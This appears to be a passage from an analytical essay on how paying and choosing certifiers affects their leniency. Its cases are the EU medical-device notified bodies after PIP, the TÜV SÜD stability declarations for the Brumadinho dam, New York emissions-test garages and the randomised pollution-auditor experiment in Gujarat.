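### The fictitious hip implant

Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as representatives of a Chinese company that wanted to sell a hip replacement in Europe. Experts had written a file for the fictitious hip, modeling it on a banned implant that had reportedly caused problems in thousands of patients.

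Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved a hip implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one body told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The same body quoted a fee that depended on whether the hip passed. The 1993 directive already prohibited basing certifiers' pay on the results of their inspections.

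*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with a company that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The company had more than 1,000 clients, and in its presentation it came close to guaranteeing that the hip would reach the European market. Manufacturers that use an intermediary like this don't have to find out for themselves which certifiers are lenient.

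Only 4 of 14 certifiers raised concerns about the hip, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a specialist news site. If the other ten would have approved it, those four would have protected few patients, because a manufacturer choosing certifiers at random would have had a 71% chance of approval from the first and a 93% chance from at least one of the first two.

The reporters obtained sales talk and provisional views but no certificate, and a full review might have rejected the hip. Team-NB, the certifiers' association, responded in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) by pointing to a code of conduct that its members now had to follow. Still, the offers show certifiers competing on leniency, which the PIP judgments did not show.

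### What the joint inspections found

Until 2013, each EU country supervised its own notified bodies. That February, experts from other countries and the European Commission began joining the national authorities on inspections, which were voluntary at first. *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reported that by October the teams had inspected twelve notified bodies, and at least five had received sanctions.

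The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) covers inspections in 22 of the 23 countries that had notified bodies (device certifiers). Inspectors found between 5 and 20 breaches in every inspection. In about half of the countries, the certifier had between one and six major breaches. The most common failings were in proving that staff were qualified, reviewing manufacturers' clinical evidence and sampling the technical files of medium-risk devices. Authorities suspended some certifiers or narrowed the range of devices they could approve, and one certifier lost its authorisation completely. Several others gave up device certification in 2013 before an inspection had been announced.

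Of 22 certifiers inspected in the first year, only five had ever made a surprise visit. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so in their contracts, terms or certificates but had never used it. This is some evidence that competition for clients kept audits undemanding across the industry. There may also be a simpler explanation, since about half of the member states had not yet asked for such visits in autumn 2012.

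These inspections examined certifiers' staff and procedures but did not recheck the devices, so they could not show how many unsafe devices the certifiers had approved.

### From the 2013 measures to the new regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* required a joint inspection before a country could authorise or reauthorise a certifier. One of the first five compulsory inspections ended in a refusal.

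The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples from production and rotate their auditors. If a manufacturer might substitute a raw material, certifiers were to check that its purchases of that material matched its output. At PIP, that check would have shown that the company bought too little approved gel for the implants it made.

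In 2017 the European Union replaced the old directives with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which turned much of this into law (European Union, 2017). The MDR has applied since May 2021. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests. A country that wants to authorise a certifier must now send its preliminary assessment to the Commission. Within 14 days the Commission appoints a team, normally of three experts, to assess the certifier jointly with the national authority (MedDeviceGuide, *Notified bodies*).

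The MDR also requires certifiers to make unannounced visits and test sampled products, but only once every five years, less often than the 2013 recommendation. A fraud that began just after one surprise visit could run for almost five years before the next. Certifiers must also carry out ordinary audits every year and, for the highest-risk devices, compare the quantity of materials bought with the number of devices made, where appropriate.

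A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. This rotation limits how familiar an auditor becomes with a manufacturer, but the replacement works for the same certifier, which still wants to keep the client.

For certain high-risk devices, including most new implants in the highest risk class, the certifier must send its report on the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts before issuing a certificate. The panel can decline to comment, and the certifier may depart from the panel's opinion if it explains why. This review is still the MDR's nearest equivalent to a backcheck, because the manufacturer does not choose the panel. The review would not have caught PIP, because the panel reads documents and PIP's documents described the approved gel.

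### How Article 53 limits shopping

Article 53 of the MDR begins by confirming that a manufacturer may apply to any notified body authorised for its type of device. It then restricts that choice in three steps:

1. The manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment.
2. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, the certifier must notify all the other certifiers through the EU's device database, Eudamed.
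3. When the manufacturer applies elsewhere, it must declare any earlier withdrawal and give information about any refusal of the same assessment.

| Rule | Shopping it prevents | Shopping it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No parallel applications | Collecting several verdicts at once and using the best | Applying to one certifier after another |
| Notice of withdrawals | Quietly dropping an application that looks likely to fail | Sounding out certifiers before applying |
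| Declaration of withdrawals and refusals | Presenting a rejected device as a new case | Altering the device enough to need a different assessment |

Skreta and Veldkamp pointed out the last of these gaps in credit ratings too.

A manufacturer that has been refused can still apply to another certifier, so the value of disclosing the refusal depends on how the next certifier reacts. If each certifier again has an independent 20% chance of passing a poor device, the chance that at least one of three passes it is 49%. If a known refusal halved the chance at the second and third certifiers, the total would fall to 35%. If they ignored the refusal, Article 53 would only slow the manufacturer down.

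Certifiers have some reason to react to an earlier refusal, because a court could treat it as a warning sign. A certifier that approved the device anyway would then find it harder to argue that it had no reason for suspicion.

The notices depend on Eudamed, a database that was late. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices and Regulation (EU)2017/746* (2025) gives 28 May 2026 as the date when use of the database's section on certifiers and certificates becomes mandatory, five years after the MDR took effect. Until then, certifiers could use it voluntarily, and notices of withdrawal not entered there had to be sent by other means.

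Article 53 does much less to prevent catering. A manufacturer whose first certifier is lenient has no refusal to declare, and the Czech offer in 2012 would not have triggered any of the three rules. A manufacturer that already has a certificate can also move to another certifier under a separate article, so it can still threaten to leave.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and the EU has carried this arrangement over into parts of its AI Act. The MDR requires certifiers to resist financial pressure and publish their standard fees, but it does not remove the source of the pressure. The European Parliament had considered allowing only special notified bodies to handle certain high-risk devices. Françoise Schlemmer, the director of Team-NB, opposed the plan, according to *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015), and the final law left it out. The plan would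 have given manufacturers of those devices fewer certifiers to choose from, though they would presumably still have paid them.

### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

Every existing certifier had to qualify again under the MDR. By December 2020, 44 of the 49 certifiers authorised under the old directives (not counting Turkish ones) had applied, but only 18 certifiers had received authorisation, according to *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020). The number had reached 51 by October 2025, with 12 more applications pending.

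Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates for existing devices and had to supply more clinical evidence to get them. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, nearly twice as long as before.

The EU responded by postponing its deadlines. The pandemic delayed the MDR by a year, to May 2021. Certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, but in 2023 legislators extended them for manufacturers that met certain conditions. These manufacturers can keep selling high-risk devices under the old certificates until the end of 2027, and medium-risk devices until the end of 2028. Some implants may therefore still be on sale without a full MDR assessment in 2027, 17 years after the PIP fraud came to light.

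The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the costs of complying as high and often disproportionate, especially for small manufacturers. It reports that some devices have become less available, particularly innovative ones and those for small groups of patients. Reduced availability can also harm patients and belongs in any comparison with the old system, which approved devices faster but sometimes on too little evidence.

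The backlog has since eased. Team-NB's members counted 2,780 certificates under the two new regulations in 2022 and 16,453 in 2025, according to *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Certifiers have cut staff as work has declined. Schlemmer said in May 2026 that certifiers had doubled their number of auditors since 2017 and might now have too many, according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*.

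This could affect how strict certifiers are. When every certifier has a queue of more than a year, a manufacturer cannot easily threaten to leave, so the shortage probably protected strict certifiers from pressure. A certifier with idle auditors has more to lose when a client complains. No study appears to have tested whether certifiers became more lenient as the queues shortened, but the catering condition suggests that authorities should watch for leniency now.

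### Did certification become more accurate?

Certifiers became more willing to act against their clients. According to a Team-NB survey described in SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015), they withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014, for reasons including serious breaches and manufacturers' refusal to be audited. By April 2014, most of the 42 certifiers at a Commission meeting were trying out surprise visits or already making them.

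This shows that certifiers did more checking, but not that they approved fewer unsafe devices. When the Commission reviewed its PIP measures in 2014, it had no reliable information on the number of surprise visits certifiers had made or their effect, according to WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* (2014). The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*, a later summary, credits the joint inspections with making certifiers' standards more consistent, but the Commission was one of the bodies that ran those inspections.

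In its 2025 evaluation, the European Commission found that the new regulations were strengthening device safety. But it could not estimate what would have happened without them, because there were no consolidated EU statistics on device safety under the old directives and the pandemic disrupted the years that followed. In its reform proposal, the Commission acknowledges that it is hard to show that the regulations are meeting their safety goals because clinical evidence is incomplete and unevenly assessed. Certifiers still differ in how they assess devices, more than a decade after the first joint inspections.

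Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Authorities could have a second certifier reassess a random sample of approved files, or submit another fictitious implant. They could also compare serious incidents across certifiers, after adjusting for the kinds of device each handles. Eudamed might eventually allow that comparison, but at the end of 2025 its section for incident reports was not yet available.

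### The reform proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. It estimates that the changes would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate given the urgency.

The proposal would tighten supervision of certifiers but reduce their checks on devices. Experts from the Commission and other countries would take part in regular monitoring of certifiers, not only in their authorisation, and the expert panels would have a larger advisory role. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Certifiers would instead review each device periodically, in proportion to its risk, and would be less involved in assessing low- to medium-risk and medium- to high-risk devices. They could do routine audits every two years instead of annually where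 justifiable, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023*. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that certifiers would also face time limits for completing assessments.

A smaller change in the proposal could make shopping easier. It gives certifiers and manufacturers a legal basis for "structured dialogue" before an application as well as after it. These talks can spare manufacturers wasted work, but a manufacturer could hold them with several certifiers and apply to the most encouraging one. Article 53 would not prevent this because it covers only formal applications. Banks used preliminary reviews by rating agencies in much the same way.

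The certifiers' main objection is that the reform would largely abolish surprise visits, as they warned in an open letter that TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* publicised in July 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, expects that certifiers would in many cases discover defects only after a suspicion had arisen or someone had been hurt. The reform would move the rules back towards the position in Schmitt.

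The certifiers have a financial interest, since fewer audits mean less income, and TÜV-Verband says the reform endangers their economic basis. But they are right that surprise visits should not be limited to cases of suspicion, because visits made only on suspicion do little against a manufacturer that, like PIP, is good at avoiding it.

Team-NB's own alternative has a similar weakness. RAPS reports that Schlemmer suggested restoring some of the surveillance and rewarding manufacturers that pass several audits by making later audits fewer and shorter. PIP kept its certification through 13 audits, so it might well have qualified. It would be safer to shorten only the announced audits.

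By July 2026 the European Parliament's lead committee had a draft report with amendments, which the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). In August a trade group asked for notified bodies to get access to Eudamed, arguing in RAPS's *Euro Roundup* that the bodies needed it to target their checks by risk, as the reform intends. In late September the text could still change, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, who expected the chance to influence it to end that autumn.

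## The stability certificate of the Brumadinho dam

In 2018, Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, needed an outside engineer to certify a dam at its Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. Brazilian mining companies did not have to tell a new certifier about an earlier refusal, as European device makers now do. One consultancy had calculated a safety margin far below the recommended level, and prosecutors say that another declined to sign. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from the TÜV Rheinland that certified PIP, declared the dam stable twice that year. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The families count 272, including the unborn children of two victims.

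### What the engineer had to certify

Tailings are the wet, finely ground rock left over after a mine extracts the ore. Mines often store them behind a dam and raise the dam as the waste builds up. At Brumadinho the owners used the cheap "upstream" method, in which each new step of the wall rests partly on tailings already deposited, so the wall's strength depends on the waste beneath it. If something disturbs loose, waterlogged tailings, the water between the grains can suddenly take the load and the whole mass flows like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

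Under Brazilian rules from 2017, the owner of a high-hazard dam had to send the mining regulator a stability declaration every March and September. The owner's staff could prepare the March declaration, but the September one had to come from an outside engineer, whom the owner chose and paid. A fuller safety review every few years also ended in a declaration. An owner that could not produce a positive declaration faced a shutdown.

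The main number behind such a declaration is the factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength of the material ÷ stress acting on it,

calculated along the surface where the dam would most easily slide. At 1 the dam is on the point of failing. Engineers work it out for "drained" conditions, in which water has time to escape, and for "undrained" conditions, in which it doesn't. The undrained figure is the one that matters for liquefaction. The Brazilian technical standard of the time set a minimum of 1.5 for normal drained conditions but left the undrained minimum to the engineer's judgement. A panel of experts that Vale had convened recommended at least 1.3 in late 2017.

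### The consultants who objected

Vale had hired Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy, to study the risks of its dams, and TÜV SÜD's subsidiary, known as Bureau, to carry out the periodic safety review. In November 2017 Potamos calculated an undrained factor of safety of 1.06.

Vale did not simply accept this. In testimony quoted in a congressional inquiry document published by the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, Potamos engineer Maria Regina Moretti described a meeting with more than 20 people from Vale and an outside specialist as one more attempt to change her firm's methods. The same document quotes a Potamos director, who wrote that the review was Bureau's responsibility and that Bureau had to decide whether to accept Potamos's work or Vale's suggestions. Strictly speaking, then, Potamos stood by an unwelcome number but did not refuse a certificate, because issuing one was not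 its responsibility.

In December 2017 Vale signed a contract with TÜV SÜD to assess liquefaction at the dam and propose solutions, according to BBC's *Brazil dam*.

A clearer refusal came the following September. State prosecutors say that Tractebel, an engineering firm Vale had hired for the regular inspection, refused to sign a declaration for this dam because the undrained factor of safety was below 1.3, and that Vale had TÜV SÜD sign instead.

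Fox News (2019) reported that Vale fired two auditing firms for refusing to certify the dam and then hired TÜV SÜD. But a report by Brazilian labour inspectors, published on gov.br, lists stability documents that TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had already written in 2017. Vale could therefore give more of the work to a firm it was already paying instead of searching for a lenient new one.

### The certifier's emails and the two declarations

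TÜV SÜD's engineers soon had the same problem as Potamos. In May 2018 one of them wrote in an internal email quoted by Fox News that "everything points that it won't pass". According to Brazilian press reports of the same email, he gave the minimum as 1.3 and said that the firm could not, strictly, sign the declaration, but that refusing would stop the whole mine. He expected Vale to pressure the firm, as always, and ask whether it would sign. A message two days later said that the results left the company "in a very vulnerable position".

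After the collapse, this engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign. He said he took the question as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract.

TÜV SÜD had a good deal to lose, since its contracts with Vale at and around the site were worth €4 million, according to the BBC. The contracts included the work on liquefaction, so the firm was certifying a dam that it was also being paid to help fix. One attempted fix was to drill horizontal drains into the dam, but on 11 June 2018 the drilling caused a leak.

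TÜV SÜD issued its first declaration two days later. Its analysis gave an undrained factor of safety of 1.09. Brazilian investigators found that the company had treated 1.05 as sufficient and had cited academic work on slope stability to support this.

| Undrained factor of safety | Origin | Shortfall in strength that would bring the dam to the point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Minimum that TÜV SÜD accepted, according to investigators | 5% |
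| 1.06 | Potamos's result, 2017 | 6% |
| 1.09 | TÜV SÜD's result, 2018 | 8% |
| 1.30 | Minimum that Vale's expert panel recommended | 23% |

The last column is 1 − 1/*F*, where *F* is the factor of safety. It shows how far the material's real strength could fall below the estimate before the dam was on the point of sliding.

The engineers lacked the excellent data that might have made an 8% margin tolerable. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), an English digest of TÜV SÜD's audit, the stability analysis depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure. None of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been correctly installed, and some of their readings jumped without explanation. The auditors also had no information on what might trigger liquefaction. If liquefaction did occur, the entire dam would fail at once, because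 the critical surface ran from the top of the dam almost to its foundation.

TÜV SÜD signed the second declaration on 26 September 2018. The accompanying report certified the dam as sound but made 17 recommendations, according to Engineering News' *Audit of burst Brazil dam found issues with drainage, monitoring*. The report noted cracks in drainage channels and called for a new system to detect tiny movements in the soil. In November, a TÜV SÜD email said, "This dam has a liquefaction problem."

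### The collapse

The dam failed at lunchtime on a Friday, and the tailings buried a Vale dining hall. About 250 of the dead worked for Vale, according to Brito and Boadle in *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*. Engineers who investigated the failure confirmed that the tailings had liquefied. There had been no visible warning, and drone video from a week earlier showed nothing wrong.

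The dam might well have collapsed even if TÜV SÜD had refused to certify it. Vale had stopped adding tailings in 2016, so closing the mine would not have made the dam any stronger. But far fewer people would have been working and eating below the dam. The families suing TÜV SÜD in Munich make roughly this argument, saying that a refusal would have kept people out of the mine and led to evacuations nearby.

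### What the companies answer

The calculated factors, the two declarations, the contracts and the emails are all on record, but their significance is disputed. The SEC (2022), which could act because Vale sold securities in the United States, alleged that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. According to a summary in a collection of case records at NYU School of Law, the SEC specifically alleged that Vale removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to get the declarations. Brazilian prosecutors go further and allege that Vale rewarded cooperative consultants with contracts and retaliated against the others.

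Vale denied the SEC's allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). In March 2023 it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case, so no American court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Vale has also said that it followed the recommendations in TÜV SÜD's September report and that the dam had valid declarations from an outside specialist. The dam did have valid declarations, but they do little to support Vale's defense if the company pressed the specialist to sign them.

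TÜV SÜD says its declaration described the dam's condition when the firm sent it to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report accompanied it. The firm's main legal defence is that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

That defence is stronger than it may look. The BBC refers to an official safety level that the analyses failed to reach, but 1.3 was a recommendation, and the written standard let the engineer choose the minimum for undrained conditions. An engineer could argue in good faith that a lower figure was acceptable for an old dam that was no longer growing. But in an email of May 2018, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers called 1.3 the minimum and thought it ruled out signing. The firm may have changed its position for technical reasons, but it did so within a month, after its calculations had fallen below 1.3 and while it expected pressure from the client.

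In 2019 Brazil's mining regulator set the minimum safety factor for undrained conditions at 1.3. At the first deadline after the collapse, in March of that year, the owners of more than 50 dams failed to produce a positive stability declaration. Some of those dams presumably fell short because the rule was stricter. But engineers had also just seen colleagues jailed over a declaration they had signed, and nobody has worked out how much of the new caution came from the stricter rule and how much from the arrests.

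### The courts by late 2026

The criminal case in Brazil has so far been mostly about procedure. In 2020 a state court accepted charges, including intentional homicide, against 16 people and two companies, Vale and TÜV SÜD, according to the campaign group MAB (2025). The Superior Court of Justice then ruled that the case belonged in federal court and had to start again, and federal prosecutors took up the charges in 2023.

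A regional court dropped Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, from the case in 2024 for lack of evidence. The Superior Court of Justice reversed that decision by a majority on 7 April 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). The mining news site's *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO* explains that the Superior Court found the lower court had overstepped its powers. In June, one Vale engineer and three from TÜV SÜD asked the Superior Court to throw out the proceedings against them (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026). The trial began in February 2026 and was still going on in early December, without a verdict.

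In Munich, more than 1,500 claimants are seeking over €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Settlement talks failed in 2021. Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* reports that the court resumed hearings on 2 December 2026 after a break of several months, with further sessions planned for 3 and 10 December. The court called two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer as witnesses. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that the engineers who certified the dam were among those due to testify.

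The claimants are suing the German parent of the subsidiary that signed the declarations, so they have to show that the parent shares responsibility. The judges mainly want to know what the German engineer knew and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from it. The technical reports that the court commissioned had not arrived by late November, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (KNA, 2026).

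Munich prosecutors have separately been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They have not decided whether to charge him, and the time limit runs out in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the original complaint.

### A dispute about the pass mark

Shopping usually works because assessors measuring the same thing get different answers, but at Brumadinho the answers were almost the same. Potamos's 1.06 and TÜV SÜD's 1.09 are both far below 1.3, and the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. The dam passed because the pass mark was lowered. Griffin and Tang had to compare hundreds of mortgage deals to show that a rating agency was departing from its own model. At Brumadinho the result and the threshold are both numbers, so a single case is enough to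 show where the standard moved, although it can't prove why.

Brumadinho is also unusual because the assessors' objections are on record. Issuers of mortgage securities could keep an unwelcome preliminary rating private, and no certifier is known to have refused PIP. The objections at Brumadinho became public only because police seized emails and questioned witnesses after 270 people had died. If Vale had been required to send Potamos's calculation and Tractebel's refusal to the regulator along with TÜV SÜD's declaration, an official could have asked in September 2018 why TÜV SÜD was satisfied.

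The contracts give a rough idea of how strong the incentive was. Reuters reported in February 2019 that an internal Vale document had put the chance of a collapse at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the company's own limit. The chance over the six months or so until the next declaration was therefore about 1 in 10,000. Even if TÜV SÜD had foreseen a claim of €600 million, its expected cost at those odds would have been only €60,000. Its contracts were worth €4 million, which would have yielded €400,000 in profit at a 10% margin.

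The comparison reverses if the engineers thought a collapse was much more likely than Vale did. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected cost would be €6 million, more than all the contracts together were worth. The comparison also leaves out the risk of prison for the person who signs. But a certifier that trusted Vale's estimate had little financial reason to refuse, however large the eventual damages.

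A flat fee for the certificate would not have removed the pressure either, because Vale could have paid TÜV SÜD the same amount whatever it found about this dam and still withheld the next contract for another dam. A rule on certification fees would also have to cover the assessor's other work for the same client.

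## Field studies of vehicle tests and pollution audits

New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test. Between 2007 and 2010 a garage could charge about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so drivers could not pay extra for leniency. But most garages that test cars also repair them, and servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year. A garage that failed a car therefore risked losing repair work worth much more than the test fee, a risk similar to the one TÜV SÜD faced with its contracts at Brumadinho.

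*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used vehicle emissions testing to study how competition affects leniency. Emissions tests suit this question much better than assessments of dams or implants, because thousands of garages carry out the same test on similar cars.

### Emissions tests in New York

For cars built since 1996, the inspector connects a device to the car's computer, which records faults in the engine and emissions controls. A car fails if its warning light is on or if the computer has left too many self-checks unfinished. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored faults before the test. This also resets the self-checks, but the rules allow one or two to remain unfinished, so a faulty car can sometimes pass before the computer detects the fault again.

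Bennett and colleagues obtained the results of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Cars passed 93% of the time. Nobody had tested the cars again, so the researchers inferred leniency from the pass rates. They compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, area and the year of the test. Any one car may be in unusually good condition, but a garage that passes a larger share of its cars than other garages with similar customers is probably lenient.

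Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by roughly 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that each nearby competitor removed about one failure in 80. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had had a competitor within two blocks. About two million tests did end in failure, so the increase would have been around 2%. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competitors within two blocks therefore explain only a little of the leniency. The study cannot show how much comes from letting drivers choose a garage at all,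 because even an isolated garage competes with others a short drive away.

An owner whose car failed its test was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Owners of luxury cars switched garages less readily, and for their cars competition had no significant effect on the pass rate. New garages badly needed customers, since about three-quarters of them closed within two years, and they responded to competition more strongly than established garages did.

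### Other explanations for the pass rates

Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for reasons unrelated to competition, such as mechanics learning from one another. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of city governments, universities and utilities. These garages have no customers to lose, yet their pass rates fell as the number of nearby garages increased, and the fall was larger than the rise at ordinary garages. Competition doesn't explain this fall, so areas with many garages may differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed.

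A second check used a change in the testing rules. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier can pass with two unfinished self-checks, while newer cars are allowed only one, which makes erasing faults a less reliable way to cheat. Competition raised pass rates among the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, as one would expect if garages were cheating. But older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for any effect to show up. A comparison limited to the 2000 and 2001 models would have been more convincing.

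Competition might also have made the tests fairer. A garage with no competitors nearby could fail sound cars to sell repairs, and a nearby competitor would make that harder. Bennett and colleagues think garages have little to gain from failing sound cars, because drivers can have the car retested elsewhere and can get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs. However, drivers with no other garage nearby are the least likely to seek a retest.

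The results for departing customers, luxury cars and older models are all consistent with lenient testing, which remains the most likely explanation. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect, since garages choose where to open. Pass rates alone also cannot show which verdicts were wrong. Identifying those requires repeating the measurement, as researchers did in India.

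### How Gujarat's plants hired their auditors

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded research on the scheme. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The reports went to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

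The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' measurements, so the threat of losing a licence was weak.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit and could get one for as little as $200. Measuring the pollution properly cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up.

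### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
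| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about $480 on average | $900 in 2009; $700 to $1,050 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Backchecks | None until late 2010, and none that affected the auditor | 20% of readings |

Under random assignment, a plant could not dismiss a strict auditor or reward a lenient one with the next year's contract. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, an arrangement some people now propose for AI evaluation. They set the fee high enough to cover the full cost of the measurements and a modest profit.

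Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. Auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked, but in the first year the researchers specified no penalty for inaccuracy.

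In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. For an audit team with the maximum of 15 plants, the difference between the top and bottom rates was $5,250 a year.

### What the backchecks found

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles in smoke. Backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors even overstated the pollution at some very clean plants. They may have measured nothing and written down a number just under the limit, since overstating pollution would not please a client.

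Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheckers were, so some may have run more cleanly for the audit. That could be an innocent explanation for part of the gap, but it would not explain why nearly three-quarters of the readings fell just below the limit. The plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates in advance.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate false reports. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

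Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. Since the firms' skill and character were the same in both cases, their incentives must account for most of the difference.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% fall.

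Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

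How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave only the worst polluters much reason to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and some of the plants' spending on pollution control. They put the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

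### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual rules, because every plant under the new rules received the whole package. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have produced useful results. The researchers also thought some parts would fail on their own. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. Backchecks would deter less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

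The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When bonus pay for accuracy began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. The bonus probably contributed, but it began for every auditor under the new rules at once. The researchers had also shown the auditors how their 2009 readings scored, which may have made the backchecks seem more serious.

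Late in 2010 the researchers also began backchecking plants under the old rules, which still chose and paid their auditors, without warning the auditors. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues treat the result as tentative, but it suggests that backchecks can help by themselves, which may make it the most useful result for regulators who cannot change who pays.

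The higher fee alone probably did not make auditors honest. Doing the measurements properly cost about $520 more than skipping them, but the average fee was only $420 higher, so on average an honest audit under the new rules was no more profitable than a fabricated one under the old rules.

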